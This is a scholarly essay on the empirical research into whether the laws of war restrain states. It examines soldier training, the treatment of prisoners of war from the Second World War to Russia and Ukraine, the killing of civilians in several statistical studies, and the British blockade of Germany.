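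The second study, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), drew on research by Andrew Bell with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. Bell also examined American units in Iraq and Afghanistan, and found that units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even when he controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders. Terry said in an ICRC statement that formal training "continues to make a real difference on the battlefield". Bell's comparison is the best evidence that it does, but officers who choose or receive such training may differ from others in ways he did not measure.

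Cadets who learn the rules in a classroom may still break them when exhausted. Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week while instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and they were shocked when they later heard anonymized recordings of themselves. The college then added training under stress to its ethics programme. Soldiers in both armies also wanted instructors who had faced such choices in combat, and they generally rated military lawyers poorly. Armies that rely on lawyers to teach the law may therefore be using the instructors their front-line soldiers trust least.

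In one of Bell's experiments, Australian soldiers advised an imaginary commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where the attack would probably kill civilians. Some received no further information. Others learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack illegal, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Officers turned against the attack most strongly when they learned both. Soldiers below officer rank responded less to either piece of information, which is discouraging, since they have the most opportunities to commit violations on their own.

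Another experiment varied the share of comrades who opposed an attack. The effect on a soldier's opinion levelled off once about half the unit was opposed, so a trainer may not need to convince everyone. Soldiers in both armies gave more weight to punishment under their own country's law than under international law, and more still to their comrades and to what they called army values. Terry and McQuinn therefore departed from the 2004 study and recommended teaching the values behind the law along with the law itself. These experiments measured opinions about hypothetical attacks, so they are better evidence of what soldiers think they should do than of what they would do in combat.

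Loyalty to comrades can undermine the rules as easily as support them, because soldiers who would die for each other are slow to report each other's crimes. Between 1971 and 2009 the Australian military underwent 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse, and new cases kept appearing. The abuse was among the military's own members, and much of it took place in barracks, where officers can watch soldiers far more closely than on patrol.

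## Why were some prisoners of war spared and others killed?

The treatment of prisoners is the closest test of reciprocity, because each side usually holds some of the other's soldiers and can answer good or bad treatment in kind. The contrast was widest in German camps during the Second World War, where about 100,000 captured soldiers from the Western powers died, or 4 per cent, compared with more than three million Soviet soldiers, or 57 per cent. Chilton takes these figures from Morrow's book and thinks they illustrate its argument better than anything else in it. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the 1929 prisoner convention, so each side could expect the other to treat its captured soldiers decently. The Soviet Union had not ratified it, and according to Morrow, Germany therefore saw no agreement to honour.

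### The treaty and the Eastern Front

Germany was planning to kill Soviet prisoners before it had captured any. On 6 June 1941, 16 days before the invasion, the high command ordered troops to shoot political commissars, the Communist Party officials attached to Red Army units, as soon as they caught them. From July, SS squads searched the camps for Jews and Communists and shot those they found. In the autumn the army cut the rations of prisoners who could not work, and in November its quartermaster general told staff officers that these men would have to starve. By the start of February 1942, about two million of the 3.35 million Soviet soldiers captured in 1941 were dead.

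On 17 July 1941 the Soviet Union sent Germany a note through Sweden, offering to observe the 1907 Hague rules if Germany did the same, although Chilton's summary of Morrow says the Soviet Union had shown no willingness to keep the rules. Peeler calls this strategic reciprocity, in which a state applies the rules to an enemy to whom it may owe no treaty duty, hoping for the same in return, whereas legal reciprocity is a condition written into a treaty. Germany rejected the offer. It had some reason to doubt it, since the Soviet Union had executed more than 20,000 Polish captives in the Katyn massacre of 1940, and Red Army units killed captured Germans in the first weeks of the invasion. The Hague rules also gave neutral states no general right to inspect camps. But a government that wanted restraint could have tested the offer without giving up much, and German forces were already killing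 Soviet prisoners.

German military intelligence, the Abwehr, argued at the time that Soviet prisoners were protected despite the missing ratification. On 8 September 1941 the high command issued rules declaring that Soviet soldiers had lost any claim to treatment as honourable opponents. A week later the Abwehr's chief, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, signed a protest that the lawyer Helmuth James von Moltke had helped to prepare. Canaris accepted that the 1929 Geneva convention did not apply between the two states, but argued that custom did. Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, custom had treated captivity only as a means of keeping soldiers out of the fighting, not as revenge or punishment. He warned that the new rules would stiffen Soviet resistance, and attached the Soviet regulations on prisoners, which on paper largely matched the Geneva standard. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head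 of the high command, replied in a handwritten note that such objections came from a chivalrous idea of war, and that this war was about destroying an ideology.

Keitel was given the legal argument and did not dispute it, which is strong evidence that the law did not decide the matter. The lack of ratification may still have made things worse, because it gave officers with doubts an excuse and left Soviet prisoners without the neutral camp visits that Western prisoners received.

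Germany's treatment of other captives helps to separate the explanations:

| Prisoners of Germany | Had their state ratified in 1929 terms? | Could their side retaliate? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American | Yes | Yes | About 4% died |
| French | Yes | Hardly, after the defeat of June 1940 | The great majority survived |
| Polish | Yes | Hardly, after the defeat of 1939 | Many shot during the invasion; few Jewish enlisted men survived the war |
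| Soviet | No | Little in 1941, when it held few Germans | 57% died |

Poland had ratified the convention, but its captured soldiers still suffered badly, so joint ratification was not enough to protect them. Most French prisoners survived even though France could no longer retaliate, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Germany's ideology and war aims fit these two cases best. It meant to take Polish and Soviet land and regarded the people living there as inferior, while it wanted France to be quiet and cooperative.

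Ideology alone does not easily explain why most Jewish soldiers captured from the British army survived. Germany was murdering Jews all over Europe, yet it generally treated these men as British prisoners. Britain held German prisoners and would have learned of any massacre from neutral visitors. The same regime killed Jewish soldiers from the Polish and Soviet armies, whose governments could do little about it. So the threat of retaliation, backed by inspection, seems to have restrained even this government where it applied.

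Retaliation had less influence later in the war on the Eastern Front. Deaths among Soviet prisoners began to fall in 1942, after Germany decided that it needed their labour but before Stalingrad gave the Soviet Union large numbers of German prisoners. About 15 per cent of Germans in Soviet captivity died according to Soviet records, and as many as a third according to some German estimates. The Allies' treatment of German prisoners worsened once Germany had collapsed and no longer held Allied prisoners against whom it could retaliate, although food and transport were also short then.

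### The shackling crisis

Britain and Germany kept the convention fairly well toward each other until the autumn of 1942, when a quarrel over tied hands led to reprisals against prisoners, which the convention forbade. On 19 August, British and Canadian troops had raided the French port of Dieppe with orders to stop captured Germans from destroying documents. A gunner quoted in Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind* remembered being told to tie a prisoner's thumbs behind his back and loop the cord around his neck. The raid failed, and the Germans captured nearly 2,000 Canadians along with the orders. According to Malpass's thesis (2016), Germany threatened on 2 September to shackle the men taken at Dieppe, then dropped the threat when Britain assured it that no such order existed and that any that did would be cancelled.

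On the night of 3 October, British commandos raided the Channel island of Sark, tied up several German engineers and shot some of them as they tried to escape. Germany renewed its threat. The British cabinet decided on 8 October that if Germany carried it out, Britain would chain an equal number of Germans. Germany then announced that it had manacled 107 officers and 1,269 other ranks, and that it would shackle three times as many if Britain replied. Matching that would have taken 4,128 pairs of handcuffs. Britain went ahead anyway, and Time's *Men in Manacles* describes officials in Britain and Canada searching jails and courthouses for the first 1,376 pairs.

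Each government thought it was answering a breach. Churchill told the House of Commons on 13 October that the convention did not try to regulate what happened in the actual fighting (Hansard 1942). On that view, chaining prisoners in a camp violated the convention but tying them on the battlefield did not. A gap in the text had again let both sides claim to be in the right, as with the gas cylinders at Ypres.

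In 1915, when Churchill ran the Admiralty, Britain separated captured submarine crews from other prisoners as suspected war criminals. In retaliation, Germany moved British prisoners from prominent families into ordinary jails, and Britain gave way. Churchill later read a report on those reprisals and concluded that Britain should avoid them, because Hitler's government would go further than the British public would let its own government go.

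The public disliked the policy of shackling German prisoners in reprisal, as Malpass shows from letters and opinion surveys. Most critics thought it unfair to punish prisoners for what their leaders had done. One retired naval officer wrote to his local paper that reprisals against prisoners were illegal, and proposed wiping out a small German city from the air instead. Canada also objected, because many of the shackled men were Canadian and it held more Germans than Britain did. Churchill admitted in December that there had been no time to consult the Dominions (Hansard, 1942). At Bowmanville in Ontario, German prisoners who refused the shackles barricaded themselves in buildings and fought the guards with broom handles and hockey sticks, according to Legion Magazine.

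The guards did more than the governments to limit the harm. Canadian guards dropped keys so that prisoners could free themselves between roll calls. Some German guards left a box of chains for the men to put on themselves, although the ropes used in the first months had caused sores on many wrists.

Britain unshackled its German prisoners on 12 December 1942. Vance's *Men in Manacles* (1995) credits the Canadian government with persuading it to do so. Germany refused to do the same without an apology and kept shackling prisoners until 2 December 1943, when it followed a Red Cross suggestion to stop without announcing it. ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* reproduces an account that credits the Red Cross alone with ending the cycle of reprisals. That is a fair account of how Germany stopped, but Britain had stopped a year earlier without getting anything in return.

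The historian S. P. MacKenzie thinks fear of worse retaliation probably kept the dispute from going beyond handcuffing prisoners. But ten days after the shackling began, the German high command ordered its forces to kill captured commandos, even those who wore uniform or tried to surrender, and called this a reply to Allied violations. The historian Bob Moore dates the end of the "gentleman's war" over prisoners to the crisis. Britain did not return to reprisals, however, and Malpass finds no public call to shoot German prisoners after Britain learned in May 1944 that Germany had shot 50 air force officers from the camp Stalag Luft III.

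### Prisoners in the Pacific

Japan had signed the 1929 convention but, like the Soviet Union, had not ratified it. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal found that 27 per cent of the British, Commonwealth, American and Dutch prisoners in Japanese hands had died, compared with 4 per cent of British and American prisoners held by Germany and Italy. Chilton, drawing on Morrow's book, notes that the Allies, for their part, were less willing to take prisoners in the Pacific than in Europe, although they had ratified the convention and it applied the same standard in both places.

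Morrow reads Japan's failure to ratify as a signal of how it would fight, and its reasons for not ratifying suggest why the signal was accurate. The Japanese army and navy advised against ratifying in 1934, partly because Japanese soldiers did not expect to become prisoners, so the duties would fall on Japan alone. A 1941 military code told soldiers not to live on in the shame of captivity. A government that has given up on its own captured men loses little when the enemy mistreats them, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it. The same attitude explains both the failure to ratify and the treatment of Allied prisoners. This is a selection effect of the kind von Stein described, and the treaty itself explains little of that treatment.

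Race hatred is a common alternative explanation, and the historian John Dower has argued that it drove atrocities on both sides of the Pacific War. Earlier wars are evidence against it as a general cause. In 1904 and 1905 Japan and Russia, two autocracies whose peoples saw each other as racially foreign, treated each other's prisoners relatively well, and Japan also treated its captives decently in the First World War. Japan's treatment of prisoners changed greatly within a generation, even though its enemies' race was the same. Attitudes to the enemy also changed for practical reasons. Later in the Pacific War, the United States began to use good treatment to persuade Japanese soldiers to surrender.

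### Wallace's study of 79 wars

Cases like these can suggest causes but can't show which matter most. Geoffrey Wallace tried to compare the causes in *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (2012), a study of prisoners alone that covers 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He splits the largest wars into separate theatres and, like Morrow, scores each state's conduct toward each enemy.

Wallace counts only "capable captors", meaning states that ran their own prisoner policy and actually captured someone. He excludes Belgium in 1940 because records show no German soldiers in its hands. For the Korean War, he counts the United States as the captor for the whole United Nations force because it set the policy. Morrow and Jo, by contrast, assigned a standard score to sides for which they had no evidence. Wallace's rule suits this subject better because an army that held no prisoners gives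 no evidence of restraint toward them.

His measure has three levels. Low means that abuse was the exception, as in Britain's treatment of Argentine prisoners in 1982. Medium covers cases such as American treatment of North Korean and Chinese prisoners, where abuse was more common or the authorities took no firm steps to stop it. High means widespread, systematic abuse with the state's approval, as in Japan's camps. He rates six things separately: execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced service in the captor's army, hard labour, and poor housing and food. The overall score is the worst of the six, so a state that fed its prisoners properly and executed none would still score high if it tortured them as a matter of policy. This follows the law, which treats each of these acts as a serious crime, but it also gives Germany's starvation of millions the same score as much smaller crimes.

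Wallace could not code 5 per cent of cases, and his research assistants, working from the same sources, agreed on about 70 per cent of coding decisions. He then used an ordered logit, a close relative of Morrow's ordered probit. With every factor at its average, the model gives a 31 per cent chance of high-level abuse. Changing one factor at a time moves that chance as follows:

| Change | Effect on the chance of high-level abuse |
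|---|---|
| The captor is a democracy | Falls by more than half |
| The war becomes one of attrition | Roughly doubles |
| The captor wants to annex enemy territory | Roughly triples |
| The enemy's own abuse rises from medium to high | More than doubles |
| The war began after 1949 | Rises by 44% |
| Both sides hold prisoners | Falls about as much as for democracy, but could be chance |

Territorial aims had the largest effect. Wallace argues that captured soldiers are young, trained and likely to lead a revolt, so a conqueror who means to stay has a motive to get rid of them. The Katyn massacre and much of Germany's conduct in the east fit this explanation. A captor in a war of attrition is short of food and labour, so it is tempted to feed its prisoners less and work them harder. Cultural difference and relative strength had no clear effect.

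A quarter of democracies treated prisoners fairly brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them fairly well. In an interview with Rutgers Today about his 2015 book, *Life and Death in Captivity*, Wallace attributed democracies' generally better treatment of prisoners mainly to fear of retaliation and only loosely to humane values, because democratic leaders answer to the public for what happens to their own captured soldiers. The 2012 results tend to support this explanation. Democracies were 19 percentage points less likely than other states to commit the worst abuse when both sides held prisoners, and he found no clear difference when they did not. He warns that models with such combined effects fit the data no better than his main model.

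Wallace and Morrow found similar results on treaties but describe them differently. In Wallace's data, states abused prisoners less when both sides had ratified, while a state that ratified alone behaved no better, and perhaps slightly worse. The effect of joint ratification is significant only at the 10 percent level, a threshold that chance alone would meet about one time in ten. Wallace concludes that legal commitments offered few constraints except where both sides had made them. Morrow's theory is that treaties restrain states when both sides have ratified. Both also find that a state's conduct follows its enemy's, and that ratifying improves a democracy's conduct more than an autocracy's.

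Wallace and Morrow differ more sharply over method. Wallace cautions against pooling different parts of the laws of war in one analysis. His findings on prisoners do not match other scholars' findings on civilians, whom democracies treat no better than other states do, and sometimes worse. Morrow's main models pool eight parts of the laws and include a separate average for each, but they could still miss a factor that helped prisoners and harmed civilians. Wallace's main model treats the enemy's conduct as an ordinary cause, without a correction like Morrow's predicted scores, so his "more than doubles" estimate is probably too high.

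The variable for mutual captivity is also crude. It records whether both sides took prisoners at any point in the war, but not how many or when. Germany and the Soviet Union therefore count as deterring each other throughout the war, even in the winter of 1941, when Soviet camps held few Germans and most of the prisoner deaths occurred. A better measure might well have shown a clearer effect from the threat of retaliation.

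### Russia and Ukraine

Neither dataset covers the war that Russia widened in February 2022. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, and each has held thousands of the other's soldiers. Morrow's theory and the logic of mutual hostages both predict that the two sides will restrain each other, or at least treat prisoners about equally badly.

Russia and Ukraine differed less in their treatment of prisoners early in the war than they did later. In March 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Ukrainian forces had executed up to 25 Russian prisoners or soldiers who could no longer fight, and that Russian forces had executed 15 Ukrainians, most of them killed by the Wagner mercenary group. In October 2024 the office reported that 169 of the 174 Ukrainian prisoners it had interviewed since March 2023, or 97 per cent, described torture or ill-treatment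 in Russian captivity, including beatings, electric shocks and sexual violence. Of 205 Russian prisoners interviewed, 104 described torture or ill-treatment by Ukrainians, mostly before they reached an official camp, where it generally stopped. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that year that Russian authorities had committed torture as a crime against humanity.

The number of documented executions also differed. In February 2025 the UN monitors reported that 79 Ukrainian prisoners had been executed in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024, and noted that Russian public figures had called for such killings. For the whole of 2024 they documented one wounded Russian soldier killed by Ukrainian troops. The interviews with prisoners are not fully comparable, because Ukraine let the monitors into its camps and Russia did not. The Russians therefore spoke while still captive and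 may have held back, whereas the Ukrainians spoke after their release. That could account for part of the difference between 51 and 97 per cent, but it does not explain why the abuse of Russians mostly stopped once they reached a camp while the abuse of Ukrainians continued in the camps for months or years.

Ratification can't explain a difference between two parties to the same treaty. Wallace's factors explain it better, even though he estimated them on wars that ended two decades earlier. Both armies were fighting a war of attrition, but only Russia was annexing its enemy's land, and it prosecuted many captured Ukrainians as criminals, especially those from volunteer units such as Azov. Strict reciprocity has more difficulty explaining why Ukraine still showed some restraint. Ukraine depends on Western governments that watch its conduct, so it may be responding to them more than to Russia.

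Russia and Ukraine have cooperated throughout the war only on getting their own people back. They began exchanging prisoners within weeks of the invasion and resumed in January 2024 after a break of about five months. In May 2025, after talks in Istanbul, each side released 1,000 people over three days, and in February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi, each released 157 prisoners. These exchanges are specific reciprocity in Keohane's sense. They are usually one for one and completed on the same day, so neither government has to trust the other for more than a few hours. They give captors a reason to keep prisoners alive, because a dead prisoner cannot be exchanged for a living one, but much less reason not to beat them, because a tortured prisoner counts for as much as a healthy one. They also do nothing to protect soldiers who are shot while surrendering.

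## Do the treaties protect civilians from deliberate attack?

If restraint depends on what the enemy can do in return, the treaties should protect civilians less well than prisoners. Russia and Ukraine can trade prisoners because each holds some of the other's soldiers. Such bargains over civilians are rarely possible, because an invading army has whole towns in its power, while the state it has invaded may have no enemy civilians within reach. The best-known study of the question found no sign that the treaties protected civilians.

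In the death counts that Valentino and colleagues compiled, states that had joined the Hague or Geneva conventions killed no fewer enemy civilians on purpose than states that had not. The same was true of democracies that had joined, and when both sides belonged to the treaty, the case in which Morrow's theory predicts the most restraint.

They put the death tolls on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 100 deaths to 1,000 counts as much as a rise from 100,000 to a million. This keeps a few enormous massacres from deciding the result. The results held when they counted a state's own ratification whether or not its enemy had ratified, when they left out the occupations in their data, and when they fitted a different kind of model after removing the most extreme cases.

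The kind of war a state was fighting predicted the killing of civilians much better than treaty membership did. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in wars against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they had expansive aims such as conquest. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments kill enemy civilians when they believe it will force an early surrender or cripple the economy that supplies the enemy's army.

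The measure of strategy is the share of a war that each side spent fighting in a given way. The Boers fought Britain as a conventional army from October 1899, then switched to guerrilla warfare from July 1900 until May 1902, so they score 70 out of 100 for guerrilla warfare. Britain responded by burning farms and holding civilians in camps, where tens of thousands died. The length of a war is harder to interpret than strategy, because killing civilians may stiffen resistance and prolong the fighting.

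### What a null result can show

A study that finds no effect has not shown that there is none, because death tolls vary so much from war to war that a real but moderate effect is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher has 150 cases, 120 of them treaty members, and circumstances other than the treaty leave two-thirds of states with death tolls between a twentieth of the typical toll and 20 times that toll. By the usual standard of significance, the researcher could confirm an effect only if members killed at least about 70 per cent fewer civilians than non-members. A treaty that cut killing by 30 per cent would save 30,000 people in a war that would otherwise kill 100,000, but the study would miss the effect about nine times in ten.

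The small number of states outside the treaties makes this problem worse. Membership was the most common status in the data, and almost every state has joined since 1949. Researchers can still compare states by how long ago they ratified. Bussmann and Schneider found that in civil wars, the risk to civilians was larger the more time had passed since a state ratified the Geneva Conventions and Protocols. This fits Chilton's point that ratification becomes a less informative signal over time, but it could also reflect something else that changes with time, such as the age of the state or the kind of rebellion it faces.

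Selection effects, on the other hand, make the null result more convincing. If governments that plan to kill civilians stay out of the treaties, members should kill fewer civilians than non-members even if the treaties do nothing, but Valentino and colleagues found no such gap. Selection could have hidden a real benefit only if the states most likely to kill civilians were the ones that joined. That is possible, since most of the industrial powers that could bomb or blockade a whole country joined early, but the study controlled for military strength.

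A harder problem is that much of the killing of civilians broke no treaty. The 1907 convention did not prohibit starving a defended city. Germany besieged Leningrad from 1941 to 1944, and hundreds of thousands of civilians starved. In 1948 an American military tribunal tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, whose army group had begun the siege. It held that the law of the time let a besieger cut off all food and even fire on fleeing civilians to drive them back. No treaty banned starving civilians as a method of war until the first 1977 Protocol.

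The death counts include starvation, so they mix acts that the treaties forbade with acts that they did not. If an army starved 200,000 people in a lawful siege and shot 5,000 in the villages it occupied, a treaty that halved the shootings would save 2,500 people but lower the total by only about 1 per cent. The null result is therefore strong evidence that joining the treaties did not make states spare enemy civilians in general, but much weaker evidence that joining did not reduce the particular crimes the treaties named.

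Random errors in the death tolls make a moderate effect even harder to detect. Death counts also miss harm that kills few people at the time. In the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv, a Russian cruise missile destroyed a power substation and left the apartment blocks around it standing. In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler argue that the apartments were the real target, because the strike was meant to leave residents without heat, light or water until their will broke. Any deaths that follow, in hospitals or from cold, are hard to attribute to the strike. If more armies fight this way, death counts will become a worse guide to whether they are attacking civilians.

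### Pressure from allies and trading partners

In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Prorok and Appel (2014) used the same death counts as Valentino and colleagues but tested whether the treaty's effect depends on other states that could punish a warring state for killing civilians. An ally can withhold weapons, a trading partner can close its market, and fellow members of an international organisation can deny a state its benefits. For the threat of punishment to work, the outside state must care enough about the law to act, which Prorok and Appel expect of democracies, and must have something the warring state needs. They found that states that had ratified the conventions complied more when they had relatively strong democratic allies, trading partners and fellow members of such organisations.

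Outside pressure restrained German submarine warfare in the First World War, but only for a time. In March 1916 a German submarine torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex*, and the United States threatened to break off relations. Germany promised not to sink merchant ships without warning or without saving the people on board, and it largely kept the promise for the rest of the year. In February 1917 it returned to sinking ships on sight, because its leaders expected to starve Britain into surrender before American troops could affect the war. In Morrow's model, the threat of punishment likewise fails to restrain a side one battle from winning.

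In later work, the same two researchers measured how much of a state's allied military strength, and how much of its trade, came from states that had ratified the treaties, rather than from democracies. The next table shows the main estimates from one version of their model, which covers 148 cases and controls for several other factors. A figure of 2 means twice as many civilian deaths, and 0.5 means half as many. The figures assume the logarithmic scale that Valentino and colleagues used, and they are rough because many states killed no civilians.

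| Factor | Estimated multiple of civilian deaths | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| All allied strength belongs to ratifiers, compared with none | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1.0 |
| All trade is with ratifiers, compared with none | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1.2 |
| Expansive war aims | 22 | 5 to 110 |
| Counterinsurgency | 21 | 2 to 225 |
| War of attrition | 5 | 0.8 to 28 |
| The state itself has ratified | 2.3 | 0.3 to 16 |

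In the last row, the best estimate is that ratifiers killed more civilians than non-ratifiers, but the data are consistent with anything from a third as many to 16 times as many. A treaty could therefore have prevented half of all killings, though the data do rule out a restraining effect as large as the effect of war aims.

The estimates for allies and trade are large, but they compare extremes, and few states go from having no ratifiers among their allies to having only ratifiers. In this version, both estimates are also only just distinguishable from no effect. One objection is that states choose partners like themselves, so a humane government may both ally with ratifiers and spare civilians. The results held when the researchers controlled for whether a state and most of its partners were democracies, were European or had the same kind of legal system. Another objection is that ratifiers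 became more common over time, so the measure might only separate later wars from earlier ones. The effect remained when the researchers added a marker for wars after 1945.

Having allies and trading partners that had ratified was linked to fewer deaths, whether or not the warring state had ratified too. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which a treaty restrains a state because the state has promised to keep it. It suggests that a treaty may work partly by identifying the governments that will object to a massacre, even one committed by another state. This mechanism is closer to Keohane's diffuse reciprocity, in which the return may come later and from a third party, than to a reprisal. It also makes protection depend on how much a government needs its allies and trading partners, and Germany in 1941 had little to fear from the disapproval of Italy or Romania.

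### Who counted as protected

Valentino and colleagues found that ethnic and religious differences between enemies did not explain how many civilians died. Fazal and Greene (2014), in *A Particular Difference*, argued that earlier studies had tested the wrong difference. Because the laws of war began as a European project, they thought the division most likely to matter was between states that Europeans treated as members of their legal community and states that they did not. They reran three earlier analyses, by Downes, Valentino and colleagues, and Morrow, adding a variable for whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. Civilian targeting and violations of the laws of war in general were both significantly more likely in such wars.

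The link probably doesn't come from a quirk of one coding scheme, since it appeared in three datasets with different measures. It is less clear that identity was the cause. European states fought non-European ones mostly far from home and often for territory, and both conditions encourage killing civilians anyway. In the models used to study allies and trade, the effect of European identity was usually too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The divide between European and non-European states also explains little about the deadliest cases. Germany killed millions of civilians in Poland and the Soviet Union, on its own continent, and Japan did the same in China.

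Studies of wars between states also leave out the people whom the treaties excluded most completely. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, collected 193 cases of colonial war from 1816 to 2003, in which a state fought outside its borders against an opponent that other governments did not recognise as a state. Three-quarters of the states in these wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states, and mass killing was nearly twice as frequent in the colonial wars. He cites one estimate that wars of colonial expansion alone killed 25 to 30 million people, 95 per cent of them civilians.

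A Sudanese or Balinese kingdom could not ratify the Hague convention, and colonial powers did not think they owed it the convention's protection. Studies confined to recognised states cannot detect the effect of this exclusion, because every state they cover could ratify. The exclusion could explain the gap in attacks on civilians between colonial wars and others, but the two kinds of war differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to law. MacDonald found that colonial powers targeted civilians more often when their opponents fought as guerrillas, when they saw those opponents as racially different, and when a weak colonial state relied on settlers or local intermediaries to keep control. His cases also begin long before the main treaties. Still, his results make it hard to conclude from Valentino and colleagues' null result on ethnic and religious difference that identity never matters.

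### Why Morrow found an effect

Valentino and colleagues found that joint ratification made no difference. Morrow, in an article published a year later, found that it strengthened reciprocity. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things. Morrow pooled eight subjects, including the treatment of civilians, and estimated a single effect of ratification for all of them. Suppose joint ratification improved conduct by 0.4 of a level on the other seven subjects and did nothing for civilians. Civilians make up 90 of his 533 pairs of enemies, so the pooled model would report an improvement of about 0.33, and readers could not tell from that figure that civilians had gained nothing.

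In Articles of War's *Quantifying Compliance* (2024), Dworschak and Park warn that what explains conduct on one subject may not explain it on another. They note that compliance with the rules on prisoners and on chemical and biological weapons improved over time, but compliance with the rules on aerial bombing and armistices did not. Morrow opens the draft chapters of *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) by saying that limits on targeting civilians "have generally failed".

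His explanation is partly that civilians can't hit back, and his battlefield model shows what follows from this. Where the victims are civilians, the temptation to break the rule, T, is large, while V, the harm to a soldier who keeps it when the enemy doesn't, is mild. Suppose T is 0.4 and V is −0.5. If p is the share of enemy soldiers who break the rule, a soldier breaks it when his personal reluctance t satisfies

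t < 0.4 − 0.5p/(1 − p).

If the two armies behave alike, only one rate of violation satisfies this, about 24 per cent. They reach it whether they expect perfect conduct from each other or the worst. In the earlier example about shooting men who surrender, the same army could settle at 13 per cent or at 100 per cent, depending on what it expected. Here soldiers' choices hardly depend on expectations, so the theory predicts that changing expectations through a treaty would have almost no effect on crimes that soldiers commit against civilians on their own. Only discipline from above would reduce the 24 per cent.

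A government can retaliate for attacks on its civilians only if it can reach the enemy's civilians. In 1914 Germany occupied most of Belgium, while Belgium held no German towns. Morrow points out that stronger states can reach the enemy's vulnerable targets while shielding their own. When both sides can retaliate, retaliation may spread the killing. In the late summer of 1940, Britain answered bombs on London with raids on Berlin, and Germany then turned its main air attack on London. Chilton observes that if states obey treaties mainly for fear of reciprocal sanctions, human rights treaties are hard to explain, since nobody retaliates for another government's abuse of its own citizens. The rules on civilians share some of this weakness, because the victims' government may be unable to retaliate.

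Joint ratification could also reduce killing in some wars and increase it in others, as Morrow suggests. Imagine ten wars without a shared treaty in which each side kills 10,000 civilians. With a shared treaty, each side kills 1,000 in eight of those wars, but in the other two, reprisals raise the toll to 50,000 per side. Conduct improves in eight of the ten wars, yet total deaths rise from 100,000 to 108,000 per side. This helps to explain how compliance scores can improve while deaths rise, but it does not account for the finding of Valentino and colleagues. They measured deaths on a logarithmic scale, where the eight improved wars would outweigh the two worse ones, so they should have detected an improvement of that size.

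The two studies still disagree about governments. Governments decide on sieges, blockades and the bombing of cities, and Morrow's theory holds that joint ratification restrains these acts somewhat, through the threat of retaliation and the consequences of breaking a public promise. Valentino and colleagues found no such effect for civilians. Morrow's evidence for it comes mostly from issues other than the treatment of civilians, and none of his jointly ratified cases concerns bombing, which accounts for a large share of the civilians governments have killed.

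Morrow's measure is also too coarse to show much improvement in the treatment of civilians. The coders assumed some major violations wherever they had no evidence, so a treaty that prevented every killing in an obscure war would not change his scores. The death counts can reflect such a war, but they include killings that no treaty of the time prohibited.

Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, writes that the limits of studies like these have stalled progress. He instead ran a survey experiment, which gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity. But an experiment on public opinion can't show whether a government would spare a city. Two calculations with existing data would narrow the disagreement more directly. The first would estimate the effect of joint ratification on Morrow's 90 civilian pairs alone. The second would recount the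 deaths that Valentino and colleagues recorded, keeping only those caused by acts that a treaty in force at the time had banned. Either might still be too imprecise to detect a moderate effect, because so few states at war had stayed outside the treaties.

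## Does restraint give way as a war becomes costlier?

Valentino and colleagues found that states killed more enemy civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) argues that this happens because long, costly wars make governments desperate, and they attack civilians to avoid defeat and save their own soldiers. If he is right, restraint should weaken as a war goes on. Morrow's dates of first violations seem to show the opposite, because the risk that an army will break a rule for the first time is highest at the start of a war.

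### Desperation and conquest

Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) gives desperation and conquest as the two motives for attacking civilians. Starving or bombing the enemy's population lets a desperate government continue the war while limiting its own losses, and may push the enemy to give up. A government that means to annex land sees the people living there as a danger to its army and a likely source of later rebellion, so it kills them or drives them out. The book examines the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War, the bombing campaigns of the Second, Britain's war against the Boers, and ethnic cleansing in the Palestine War.

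The two motives imply different timing. Desperation takes months or years to build up, but a conqueror can plan the killing before the war starts, as Germany did with Soviet prisoners in 1941.

Downes tested both motives on wars between states from 1816 to 2003, a much longer period than Morrow's. Holding other factors constant, he linked civilian victimization to wars of attrition and to plans for annexation. He recorded only whether victimization occurred, so his analysis can't show which motive leads to more killing, though Prorok and Appel's estimates suggest it is conquest. His data also have one entry for a whole war, which doesn't show when the killing began. The claim that desperation came before the killing therefore rests mainly on histories of particular wars.

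The theory also explains some cases of restraint. Downes argues that the United States and its allies did not target civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003 because they could win quickly against much weaker enemies. He is unsure whether they would hold back against a stronger one.

### The British blockade of Germany

Downes's main case for desperation is the British blockade in the First World War. Britain began restricting food cargoes bound for Germany in August 1914, and in November it declared the whole North Sea a military area. In February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around the British Isles. Britain replied in March with an order to stop all goods going to or from Germany, including food. By then the armies had dug in along a line from the Channel to Switzerland. Britain later limited imports by neutral neighbours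 such as the Netherlands so that they had less to sell to Germany. After the potato harvest failed in 1916, many Germans lived on turnips through the winter.

Estimates of the civilian deaths run from about 400,000 to more than 750,000. *Victims of War*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Downes's book, notes that nobody knows that war's civilian losses even to the nearest million.

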